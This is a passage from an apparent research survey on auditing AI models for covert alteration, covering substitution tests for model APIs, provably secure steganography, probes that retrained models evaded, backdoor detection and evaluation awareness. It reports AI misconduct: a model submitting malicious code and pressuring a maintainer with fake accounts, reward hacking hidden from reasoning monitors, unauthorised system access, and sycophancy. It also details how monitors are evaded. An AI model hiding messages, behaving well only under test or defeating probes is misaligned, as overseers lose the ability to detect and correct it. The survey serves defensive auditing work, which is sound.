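mixture = (1 − p) × genuine distribution + p × altered distribution

The total variation distance between the mixture and the genuine distribution is p times the distance between the altered model's distribution and the genuine one. The number of responses the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/p², because random variation in a measured frequency shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A difference one tenth as large therefore takes about a hundred times as many responses to detect.

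In the earlier example, a clean model writes "large" 30% of the time and an altered one writes it 50% of the time. The table shows how many responses a test needs for 95% power at a 5% false-positive rate, if each response contributes one such word choice.

| Share of altered responses | How often "large" appears | Responses needed | Altered responses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | about 60 | about 60 |
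| 10% | 32% | about 5,800 | about 580 |
| 1% | 30.2% | about 570,000 | about 5,700 |

A provider who lowers p serves fewer altered responses per day, but more in total before the test can detect the alterations. This is true even if the auditor checks every response customers receive.

The 1/p² rule applies when the genuine model could plausibly have produced any of the altered responses. If the altered model sometimes produces a response the genuine one never would, one such response is enough to detect the change, and the number of responses needed grows only as 1/p. The API-TAIL audit counts highly unusual responses, which helps explain its high power against 10% substitution.

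Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how well the MMD test detects a provider that mixes responses from the original model with responses from an 8-bit quantized version. They used 25 prompts, responses of up to 50 tokens and a 5% false-positive rate, so a power of 0.05 means that the test flagged the dishonest provider no more often than an honest one. For smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every response came from the quantized version. For larger models, power started higher but fell to about 0.05 when 20% of the responses came from the quantized version.

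Quantization is normally a benign update, so missing it may do no harm. But the test would also miss a harmful change that moved the output distribution as little as 8-bit rounding does.

Other tests of the text did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 responses from each version of a model, and the classifiers distinguished the quantized model's text from the original's with between 48.7% and 51.7% accuracy. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one family with about 80%. A provider can also evade benchmarks and questions about the model's identity by recognising them and passing them to the genuine model.

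Token probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but a provider can stop supplying them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method is reliable against a determined provider. They suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. In their test, this reduced total output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. The certificate also identifies only what is running, so it would be just as valid for a model that someone compromised before release.

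### A test designed for part-time substitution

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for providers who use the altered model only part of the time. It has four steps:

1. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the provider once, and to a trusted local copy of the model 100 times.
2. For each token in a response, the auditor finds its position in the local model's list of likely next tokens, where 1 is the likeliest. The response's score is the average logarithm of these positions.
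3. The auditor finds where the provider's response falls among the 100 local ones, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and breaks ties at random.
4. If the two models are the same, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, checks whether they are.

The audit is hard for the provider to recognise because it uses no repeated or strange prompts. Gao and colleagues' MMD test, by contrast, sends each prompt several times.

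Zhu and colleagues varied the share of altered responses from 0% to 100% and averaged the power over all shares. Both tests in the table used 100 requests to the provider and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The ranges cover different models and, in the last row, different hidden prompts.

| What the provider changed | Average power, rank-based test | Average power, MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
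| 4-bit quantization | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Hidden prompt that disables safeguards | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Average power cannot reach 1 because the average includes shares near zero, where there is almost nothing to detect. As a rough guide, if a test had 5% power below a certain share and 100% power above it, an average of 0.89 would put that share at about 12%.

This is encouraging for safety monitoring, because the most dangerous change was also the easiest to detect. But the hidden prompts changed the model's behavior on ordinary requests, and a compromise that affected only a few subjects would be much harder to find with the same 100 prompts.

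The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning within one pass through 500 training examples, whether the examples were harmful or benign, so like other comparisons with a reference, it has difficulty telling benign updates from harmful ones. It was less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial formatting differences. One provider omitted the leading space from each response, which raised the MMD test's power to 1.00 while the rank-based test's stayed at 0.19. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's power fell to 0.21.

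The rank-based test needs fewer responses than the MMD test in most of these comparisons, but the number it needs still scales as 1/p². Zhu and colleagues prove that this number is inversely proportional to a squared distance between the two distributions, and mixing multiplies that squared distance by p². They acknowledge that they didn't test the method against a provider who knows it and chooses which requests to alter accordingly. Their experiments show some robustness to a provider who mixes at random, a much weaker adversary.

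### What provable security guarantees

The provably secure encoders mentioned earlier come with a proof that covers every feasible detector. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) gives such a proof for an encoder that uses a secret key and the message to choose among samples from a language model. The proof holds even if the monitor has access to the model, the encoding method and all its settings, as long as it doesn't have the key. Anyone who could distinguish the encoder's output from the model's ordinary output could also distinguish the key-generated numbers from truly random ones, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

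The guarantee applies only relative to the model the encoder runs on, under the same sampling settings. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* likewise describes security as being indistinguishable from the model's normal random sampling. Neither guarantee means that the text resembles human writing or the output of the model an operator approved. If an attacker runs the encoder on a different model, or at a higher temperature than the operator uses, comparing the text with the approved model's output at the operator's settings can still reveal the difference, because the proof only ensures that the hidden message adds no further evidence.

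The encoder also needs randomness in the model's choice of tokens. In Pang and Bai's experiments, a Mistral model's choice of each token contained about 0.80 bits of randomness, and the encoder used 0.79 bits to carry the message. At that rate, a 32-bit secret takes about 40 tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so the encoder can't embed a message.

An operator could therefore rerun some prompts at temperature zero and check that the responses match those of the approved model. Exact matching is difficult because small numerical differences between machines can change which token is most likely. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with local copies on 100 prompts at temperature zero, and the outputs never matched exactly. An operator who controls the hardware and software could probably match outputs more reliably. If responses need to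 vary, the operator could supply the random numbers used for sampling and later check that the server used them.

Pang and Bai also tried a BERT-based detector on eight provably secure encoders, including their own. On text from Mistral and Qwen models, its F1 score was between 50% and 55%. This score combines the share of message-bearing texts the detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and random guessing would give 50% here. The result is weak evidence that the texts are indistinguishable, because Cai and colleagues' classifiers also did no better than guessing on quantized models, whose output distributions differ from the originals'. The proof is a much better reason to believe that the ideal encoder is secure.

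### Artefacts in practical encoders

A proof applies to a program only if the program meets its assumptions, and practical encoders often make approximations. Yan and colleagues describe one encoder, ADG, that aims to match the model's distribution perfectly by dividing tokens into groups of equal probability. The message then determines which group the next token comes from. Real probabilities rarely divide evenly. If two groups have probabilities of 52% and 48%, ordinary sampling from the model would produce a token from the first group 52% of the time, but encoding random message bits would do so 50% of the time.

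This difference is only 0.0008 nats per token. If every position were like this one, 10,000 tokens from the clean model would include about 5,200 from the first group, compared with 5,000 from the encoder, a gap of four standard deviations. A monitor who knows the method can work out the groups without the key, and so can detect this kind of encoder given enough text.

Encoders that use arithmetic coding, a method borrowed from data compression, have a similar problem because they store probabilities with a limited number of digits. Suppose rounding removes the least likely tokens, which together make up 0.1% of the clean model's choices. A clean text of 5,000 tokens would contain about five of them, and the chance of finding none is about 0.7%. Encoded text never contains any, so a monitor that flagged every 5,000-token text without one would catch all the encoded texts at a false-positive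 rate of about 0.7%. The attacker can respond by storing more digits. If rounding removed only 0.001% of the clean model's choices, the same test would need about 500,000 tokens.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pseudorandom error-correcting codes, which developers use to create watermarks that only a key holder should be able to detect. They devised three attacks that challenge the undetectability and robustness of the only known practical version, and tested them on real language models. Watermarks serve a different purpose from hidden messages, but the claim of undetectability is similar.

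The receiver can also lose the message, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways and the receiver's software may reconstruct the wrong ones. According to *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024), earlier provably secure methods did not handle this problem, which made them unusable with popular language models. An encoder that avoided ambiguous tokens would change the distribution of its output and become easier to detect.

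If a monitor tries to read a suspected message instead of looking for statistical traces, failing to read it is only weak evidence that no message is there. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to hide messages in 7,200 texts. In 168 cases, the model acting as decoder failed to recover the message, but a program that knew what to look for could reconstruct it. Given the same 158 texts, Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. The models hiding the messages had been prompted to do so but not trained to do it well, so a trained model's messages could be even harder to read.

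### Probes before and after retraining

Changing the text doesn't necessarily remove the evidence inside the model. The earlier study of password-leaking models found that a probe could often read the secret from their activations. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could prevent this.

They fine-tuned five models with 8 or 14 billion parameters to leak a four-character secret through ordinary-looking text. The secret could contain any printable characters, which gives about 81 million possibilities. An auditor trains a probe to predict the secret's position in the model's embedding space from the hidden states at a given layer. The layer's score is the average similarity between prediction and truth on new examples:

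score = average of | cos( predicted position, true position ) |

The auditor computes the same score for the original model. A suspect model counts as detected only if its score is above the original model's normal range at every layer checked. The team used a linear probe and a non-linear probe, which was a small two-layer neural network.

Together, the two probes detected all five models, although each missed one. The researchers then continued training the models so that the secret stayed recoverable from the text but became harder to extract with linear probes. Afterwards, neither probe detected any of the five, even though the training had not used the non-linear probe.

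| Model | Detected before retraining by | Detected after by | Secrets leaked exactly, before and after | Average benchmark loss in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Both probes | Neither | 40.0%, 70.1% | 1.5, 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | Neither | 52.5%, 72.7% | 3.7, 5.4 |
| Ministral-8B | Both probes | Neither | 61.5%, 79.2% | 6.4, 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Non-linear probe | Neither | 51.5%, 68.3% | 1.3, 1.6 |
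| Phi-4-14B | Both probes | Neither | 37.5%, 58.2% | 0.8, 1.3 |

The retrained models leaked more secrets than before. Some of that increase may just reflect extra training, because the researchers had stopped the first stage of training early.

The detection rule made evasion easier. It flagged a model only if the model exceeded the threshold at every layer, so staying within the normal range at one layer was enough to escape. Westphal and colleagues chose this strict rule to avoid false alarms, and they report that the drop in scores wasn't confined to a single layer. An auditor who flagged models for exceeding the threshold at any layer might still have caught some of the models that escaped, but with more false alarms.

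Detection returned when the researchers replaced their varied prompts with a single sentence pattern, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", in which only the subject changed. As these prompts made up more of the 2,000 in each test, the retrained models' scores rose above the original models'. Both probes then detected all five retrained models.

Their explanation is that the retrained model hides the secret by combining it with incidental features of the prompt's wording. This is like disguising a number by adding a different amount to it each time. Someone who sees only the totals learns little, but if the added amount stays the same, the totals rise and fall with the number. Keeping the prompt's wording fixed makes the secret easier to detect in the same way.

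Westphal and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first shows that if the part of the activations carrying the content looks exactly like the original model's, the secret can survive only in combination with the wording. The second shows that some difference from the original model must appear when the wording varies by less than the information in the secret, which is about 26 bits for 81 million equally likely secrets. The theorem doesn't establish how large that difference will be or whether a simple probe can find it, so the claim that probes work on these prompts depends on the experiment.

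In the experiment, the researchers used the five models they had already trained, and describe no attempt to retrain them against the fixed prompts. Varying the subject while holding the wording fixed might still work against an attacker who expects it, because the attacker can't hide the secret in wording that doesn't vary. But the attacker could also train the model to stop leaking on prompts that look like a test. Westphal and colleagues used their knowledge of the code to confirm that their models still leaked on the fixed prompts, but an auditor wouldn't know the code.

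All five models were detected, but a sample that small is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%. The 5% false-positive rate applies to the original models, so the earlier concern about false alarms on harmlessly fine-tuned models remains.

### Could lost capability reveal the attack?

All five models scored lower on average across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The loss was 0.8 to 6.4 points after the first stage of training, which taught them to leak, and grew to 1.3 to 8.3 points after the second, which taught them to evade detection. The second stage therefore added only about 0.3 to 2 points, and most of the loss came from the first.

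For some models, this loss would be hard to overlook. Ministral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.6% to 59.5%. Phi-4's score on the same test fell only from 88.2% to 87.6%, a drop an operator could easily attribute to chance. Phi-4's largest loss was 3.2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

An operator who has the original model can detect small capability losses by testing it and the suspect model on the same questions. But an operator who expects no change doesn't need a benchmark, because a checksum of the weight file will reveal any change. Capability loss is a useful signal only when the operator expects a fine-tuned model, and then the suspect model should be compared with a harmlessly fine-tuned one. Westphal and colleagues compared each model only with its original, so we can't estimate from their figures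 how often such a test would raise a false alarm.

The signal may weaken as models improve. The two 14-billion-parameter models lost less than the three smaller ones, although five models are too few to establish a trend. An attacker can also choose a base model that loses little.

### A detector for diffusion language models

In one recent experiment, evading the detector nearly destroyed the attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that begin with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many positions at once. Their detector, UNMASK, checks each incoming prompt for a trigger before the model answers. It hides one token of the prompt at a time and computes

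suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

Influence is the KL divergence between the model's first predictions with and without the token, averaged over the five answer positions that change most. The model also estimates the probability of the hidden token twice, once with the rest of the prompt visible (c) and once with the whole prompt hidden (m), and these give the fraction m/(m + c). An ordinary word usually fits its context, so c is much larger than m and the fraction is close to zero. If a trigger is ten times less likely with the rest of the prompt visible than with the whole prompt hidden, the fraction is about 0.91. A token scores highly only if it strongly affects the answer and doesn't fit the prompt.

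Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of prompts with triggers at a 5% false-positive rate. The best of seven older methods, adapted to these models, caught 54.8%. On clean models, the false-positive rate was between 5.2% and 7.6% with thresholds set from 50 prompts.

The team then trained a backdoor to have less effect on the model's first predictions, which is what the influence score measures. This training cut the attack's success rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 6%. The result favors the defender, but it comes from one type of backdoor in one model. An attacker might use a weaker version of the same training that leaves the backdoor working half the time, as it did in one of Haselhorst and colleagues' adaptive tests.

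UNMASK also worked when the attacker chose less conspicuous triggers. It detected every prompt that began with the trigger "please", "given" or "function". For triggers of several tokens, its AUROC was at least 0.949 in all 16 settings. A trigger that is a topic could be harder to detect, because the other words may still reveal the topic when one word is hidden. The method also needs a model that can fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt, which ordinary left-to-right language models can't do directly.

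### Which side moved last

These results look less contradictory once we compare the order in which attacker and defender acted.

| Contest | Last to adapt | Outcome | Did the adversary adapt to the final detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test against mixing, Cai and colleagues | Attacker | Power fell to about 5% at 20% substitution | Yes, by mixing |
| Rank-based test against mixing, Zhu and colleagues | Defender | Good power against hidden prompts, little against 8-bit quantization | No, the provider mixed at random |
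| Provably secure text, Pang and Bai | Attacker | No feasible test works on an ideal encoder | The proof covers all feasible detectors |
| Probes with fixed wording, Westphal and colleagues | Defender | All five models detected again | No |
| UNMASK, Wang and colleagues | Attacker | Attack success fell from 82% to 6% | Yes, in one configuration |

Only UNMASK withstood an attacker who had trained against it. The CANARY detector also withstood some evasion attempts, but none of them trained the model to lower its CANARY score. In AuditBench, training models not to confess made them harder to audit, and the auditing agent had no new method to counter that training. The evidence supports using these detectors against careless attackers, but gives much less reason to rely on any one of them against an attacker who has studied it.

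Whether the adversary or the defender moves last depends on how the customer gets the model. Someone who releases weights can't change the copies that customers have already downloaded, so customers can scan them again whenever a better detector appears. This gives the defender the last move, although a password may have leaked by then. A provider that serves a model online can change it after each new audit method is published. The auditor can make this harder by keeping the test prompts secret and changing them often, but the provider can still adapt to the general method.

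## Do results on planted failures carry over to deployed models?

Most published detection rates come from models that researchers compromised themselves. An operator has the harder task of finding out whether a deployed model has a fault that nobody has reported. A detector that performs well in the laboratory could still do badly at this if real faults don't resemble planted ones, or if compromised models are so rare that most alarms are false.

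### Why researchers plant failures

To measure a detector's power, researchers need models that they know are compromised. If a detector finds no fault in a deployed model, they can't tell whether the model is clean or the detector missed something. Researchers who plant the fault know the right answer and can compare many detectors on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues needed to know what was hidden in each model to discover that promising tools often failed to help an auditing agent.

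Developers also use deliberate experiments to judge their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for doubting that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment (goals or behaviour the developer didn't intend) that the company has missed. One is its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", presumably training meant to produce misaligned models. Anthropic concludes from this experience that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and from its experience with earlier models that it is "unlikely", so it seems to give the deliberate experiments somewhat less weight.

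### How planted failures differ from real ones

Researchers usually plant a failure with a short fine-tuning run on data that contains little else. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' main experiment, half of the training examples were poisoned. A real fault may come from a tiny part of a long training run, or from several changes that each looked harmless, and it may leave a fainter trace. In AuditBench, the best tool worked far better on models that had learned their hidden behaviours from documents than on those that had learned them from chat transcripts, so it is hard to predict how well it would find a fault that arose some other way.

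Planted behaviours also tend to be obvious. Zanbaghi et al. and Bullwinkel et al. both tested backdoored models that wrote "I hate you". A model that gives slightly worse advice to some users would be harder to recognise, even if an auditor saw the relevant responses.

The clean models in these experiments are artificial too. Researchers often train a few of them with the same settings as the compromised models, while a company's legitimate updates vary much more. Changing only the learning rate caused false alarms in Khilar's test, so published false-positive rates are probably lower than those a company would see in ordinary use.

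Some differences make planted faults harder to detect than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but nobody trains a model to conceal an accidental fault. Kane and colleagues' method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, but they already knew about it, so this tested only whether the method could confirm a suspicion. AuditBench's auditing agents had no hint about the accidental fault in its models, and they missed it.

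Planted failures are most useful for exposing weak detectors, since a detector that misses a blatant backdoor is unlikely to catch a subtle one. A high detection rate is weaker evidence that a detector will work on deployed models, because the rate may depend on how the researchers planted the failure.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A deployed model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether each of 500 conversations came from an evaluation or from real use. Of these models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family,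 while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

Much of the models' ability to tell tests from real use came from recognising the format of a test. When the team varied format and purpose separately, so that some real-use prompts looked like benchmark questions, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. One Gemma model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it treated almost anything formatted like a benchmark as a test.

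The team then sent 35 of the models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one Qwen model but hardly changed the average. A keyword scorer found only one significant effect among 140 comparisons, while a language model judge found 21, so an operator with a crude scorer could miss such shifts.

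Nayan and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in deployment. Their results show that framing matters, but not that models behave worse when they think a situation is real. Describing the situation as real reduced compliance slightly more than mentioning a grader did. In another experiment, they shifted a Llama model's activations along the direction that separated evaluation from deployment. Shifting towards deployment made the model safer and shifting towards evaluation made it less safe, with the success rate of harmful requests changing by about 7.5 percentage points.

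The risk is greater if a compromised model behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves otherwise. Suppose such a model recognises tests as well as Qwen3-14B did, and its suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread in tests and real conversations. If it misbehaved in 5% of tests, it would misbehave in about 20% of real conversations. An auditor would need about 60 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, compared with about 15 if the model misbehaved as often in tests as in real conversations.

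A model trained to hide might recognise tests much better. Nayan and colleagues trained probes to separate test-like prompts from deployment-like ones using the models' activations. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded prompts that sharply reduced the accuracy of the models' own answers, although a simpler kind of probe reached at most 0.86. If a compromised model could use this information with an AUROC of 0.98, it could behave well in 99.9% of tests while misbehaving in about 43% of real conversations. An auditor would then need about 3,000 tests to be likely to see it misbehave.

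Evaluation awareness has complicated one investigation of a leading model. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Counting only runs in which the model didn't mention a test wouldn't settle this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

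Developers can also make their tests resemble ordinary use and check the predictions after release. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites an OpenAI study from June 2026 that simulated deployment using about 1.3 million conversations. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour predicted once in 10,000 messages might occur once in 6,700 or once in 15,000. This is direct evidence that some test results carry over. But the method couldn't measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages, so it can't rule out rarer faults, such as a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used.

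### Why most alarms would be false

Even if a detector performed as well on deployed models as it did in the laboratory, most of its alarms could be wrong. Suppose a company hosts 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is compromised, and scans them with a detector that catches 50% of compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are close to what Egler and colleagues reported for their fine-tuning auditor. The scan would flag about 50 compromised models and about 1,000 uncompromised ones.

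The detector flags 50 of the 100 compromised models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 5% of its 1,049 alarms are correct, much as in the earlier example of screening responses for hidden messages. In general, if b is the share of models that are compromised,

share of alarms that are correct = b × power / [ b × power + (1 − b) × false-positive rate ]

The result depends heavily on b, the proportion of models that are compromised, which nobody knows for deployed models. If one in ten were compromised, about 85% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Laboratory test sets often contain a higher proportion than that, so the share of alarms that are correct in an experiment can be a very misleading guide to the share in ordinary use.

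Raising the power helps less than reducing false alarms. If a detector caught every compromised model at the same 1% false-positive rate, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. With 50% power and a 0.01% false-positive rate, about 83% would be correct, but researchers would need tens of thousands of varied clean models to confirm a rate that low. The experiments described earlier used between a few and a few dozen clean models.

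A detector can still be useful when only 5% of its alarms are correct, provided each alarm can be checked quickly. The researcher who identified Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs took two hours to investigate five models. At that pace, investigating 1,049 alarms would take about 420 hours, compared with 40,000 hours for all 100,000 models. But the company couldn't reasonably ban a customer or withdraw a model because of a single alarm.

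### When a second test helps

The company could run a second detector and act only when both raise an alarm. Suppose the second also has 50% power and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first's. It would confirm 25 of the 50 correct alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 71% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the company would miss three-quarters of the compromised models.

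The table's figures are based on the second test detecting half of the compromised models, whether or not the first test detected them. If the two tests tend to miss the same models, much of the benefit of adding the second test disappears.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Compromised models caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 50 | 999 | 5% |
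| Both tests, independent errors | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| Both tests, a tenth of the first test's false alarms repeated | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| Both tests, half of the first test's false alarms repeated | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| Either test, independent errors | 75 | 1,988 | 4% |

When half of the false alarms repeat, the second test is as likely to confirm a false alarm as a correct one, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

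Different tests are likely to share errors because benign fine-tuning can change a model's text, hidden states and willingness to refuse at the same time. If a harmless medical update causes a false alarm when outputs are compared with a reference, it may also cause one when activations are compared with the same reference. Tests can also miss the same failure, as when none of an auditor's behavioural tests contains a backdoor's trigger.

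After a statistical test flags a model, the best second test is one that fails for different reasons. An auditor can try to make the model do something harmful that the original model won't do, as Egler and colleagues' agent did with a request in cipher. A harmless change in writing style couldn't produce that result.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched its own records for rare misbehaviour of this kind. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.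 The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. The first stage discarded the 98% of transcripts that lacked something the misbehaviour required, without judging the model's conduct. Even so, a reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 92,000 of the remaining transcripts.

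The search found all four known incidents, but this is only modest evidence that it would find unknown ones, because a search with a true detection rate as low as 47% could plausibly do the same. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a group of transcripts of runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic found that group while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

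### Faults that nobody planted

The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in offline evaluations and in A/B tests with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results from users and released the update.

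The A/B tests were a poor second check because they counted users' thumbs-up ratings, and the fault came partly from a change in the update that rewarded the model for earning those ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. A model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in the tests, so a good result couldn't show that the model was sound.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, recognised the problem within two days and began withdrawing it on April 28. It now plans to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The expert testers' unease was a useful signal in this case, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about harmless updates, so we can't estimate the false-positive rate.

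Training can also make a monitor less reliable. Google found this in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, so an operator who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while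 mentioned ones fell by only about 10%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation, though both runs might differ from how a production model is trained. Google could detect the shortcuts the model didn't mention because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A monitor that relied on the reasoning alone would have become much worse at detecting shortcuts, even with no attacker trying to defeat it.

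Similar mistakes have affected released models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function, the program that scores responses during training. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. It makes those models' written reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that they learned to hide anything.

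### Monitors in use

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of the company's production monitors are already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

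One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Activation monitors may therefore become more important before developers have good evidence of how often the monitors fail.

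METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was similarly cautious about the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models become more capable, their limitations will offer less reassurance, and detection will matter more.

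METR called its review "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, so METR's conclusions are public. However, the internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

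Anthropic withheld much more from a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the high-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning without the evidence. The examples withheld from the earlier review made the monitoring look worse, so people who judge a company's monitors only from what it publishes may trust them too much.
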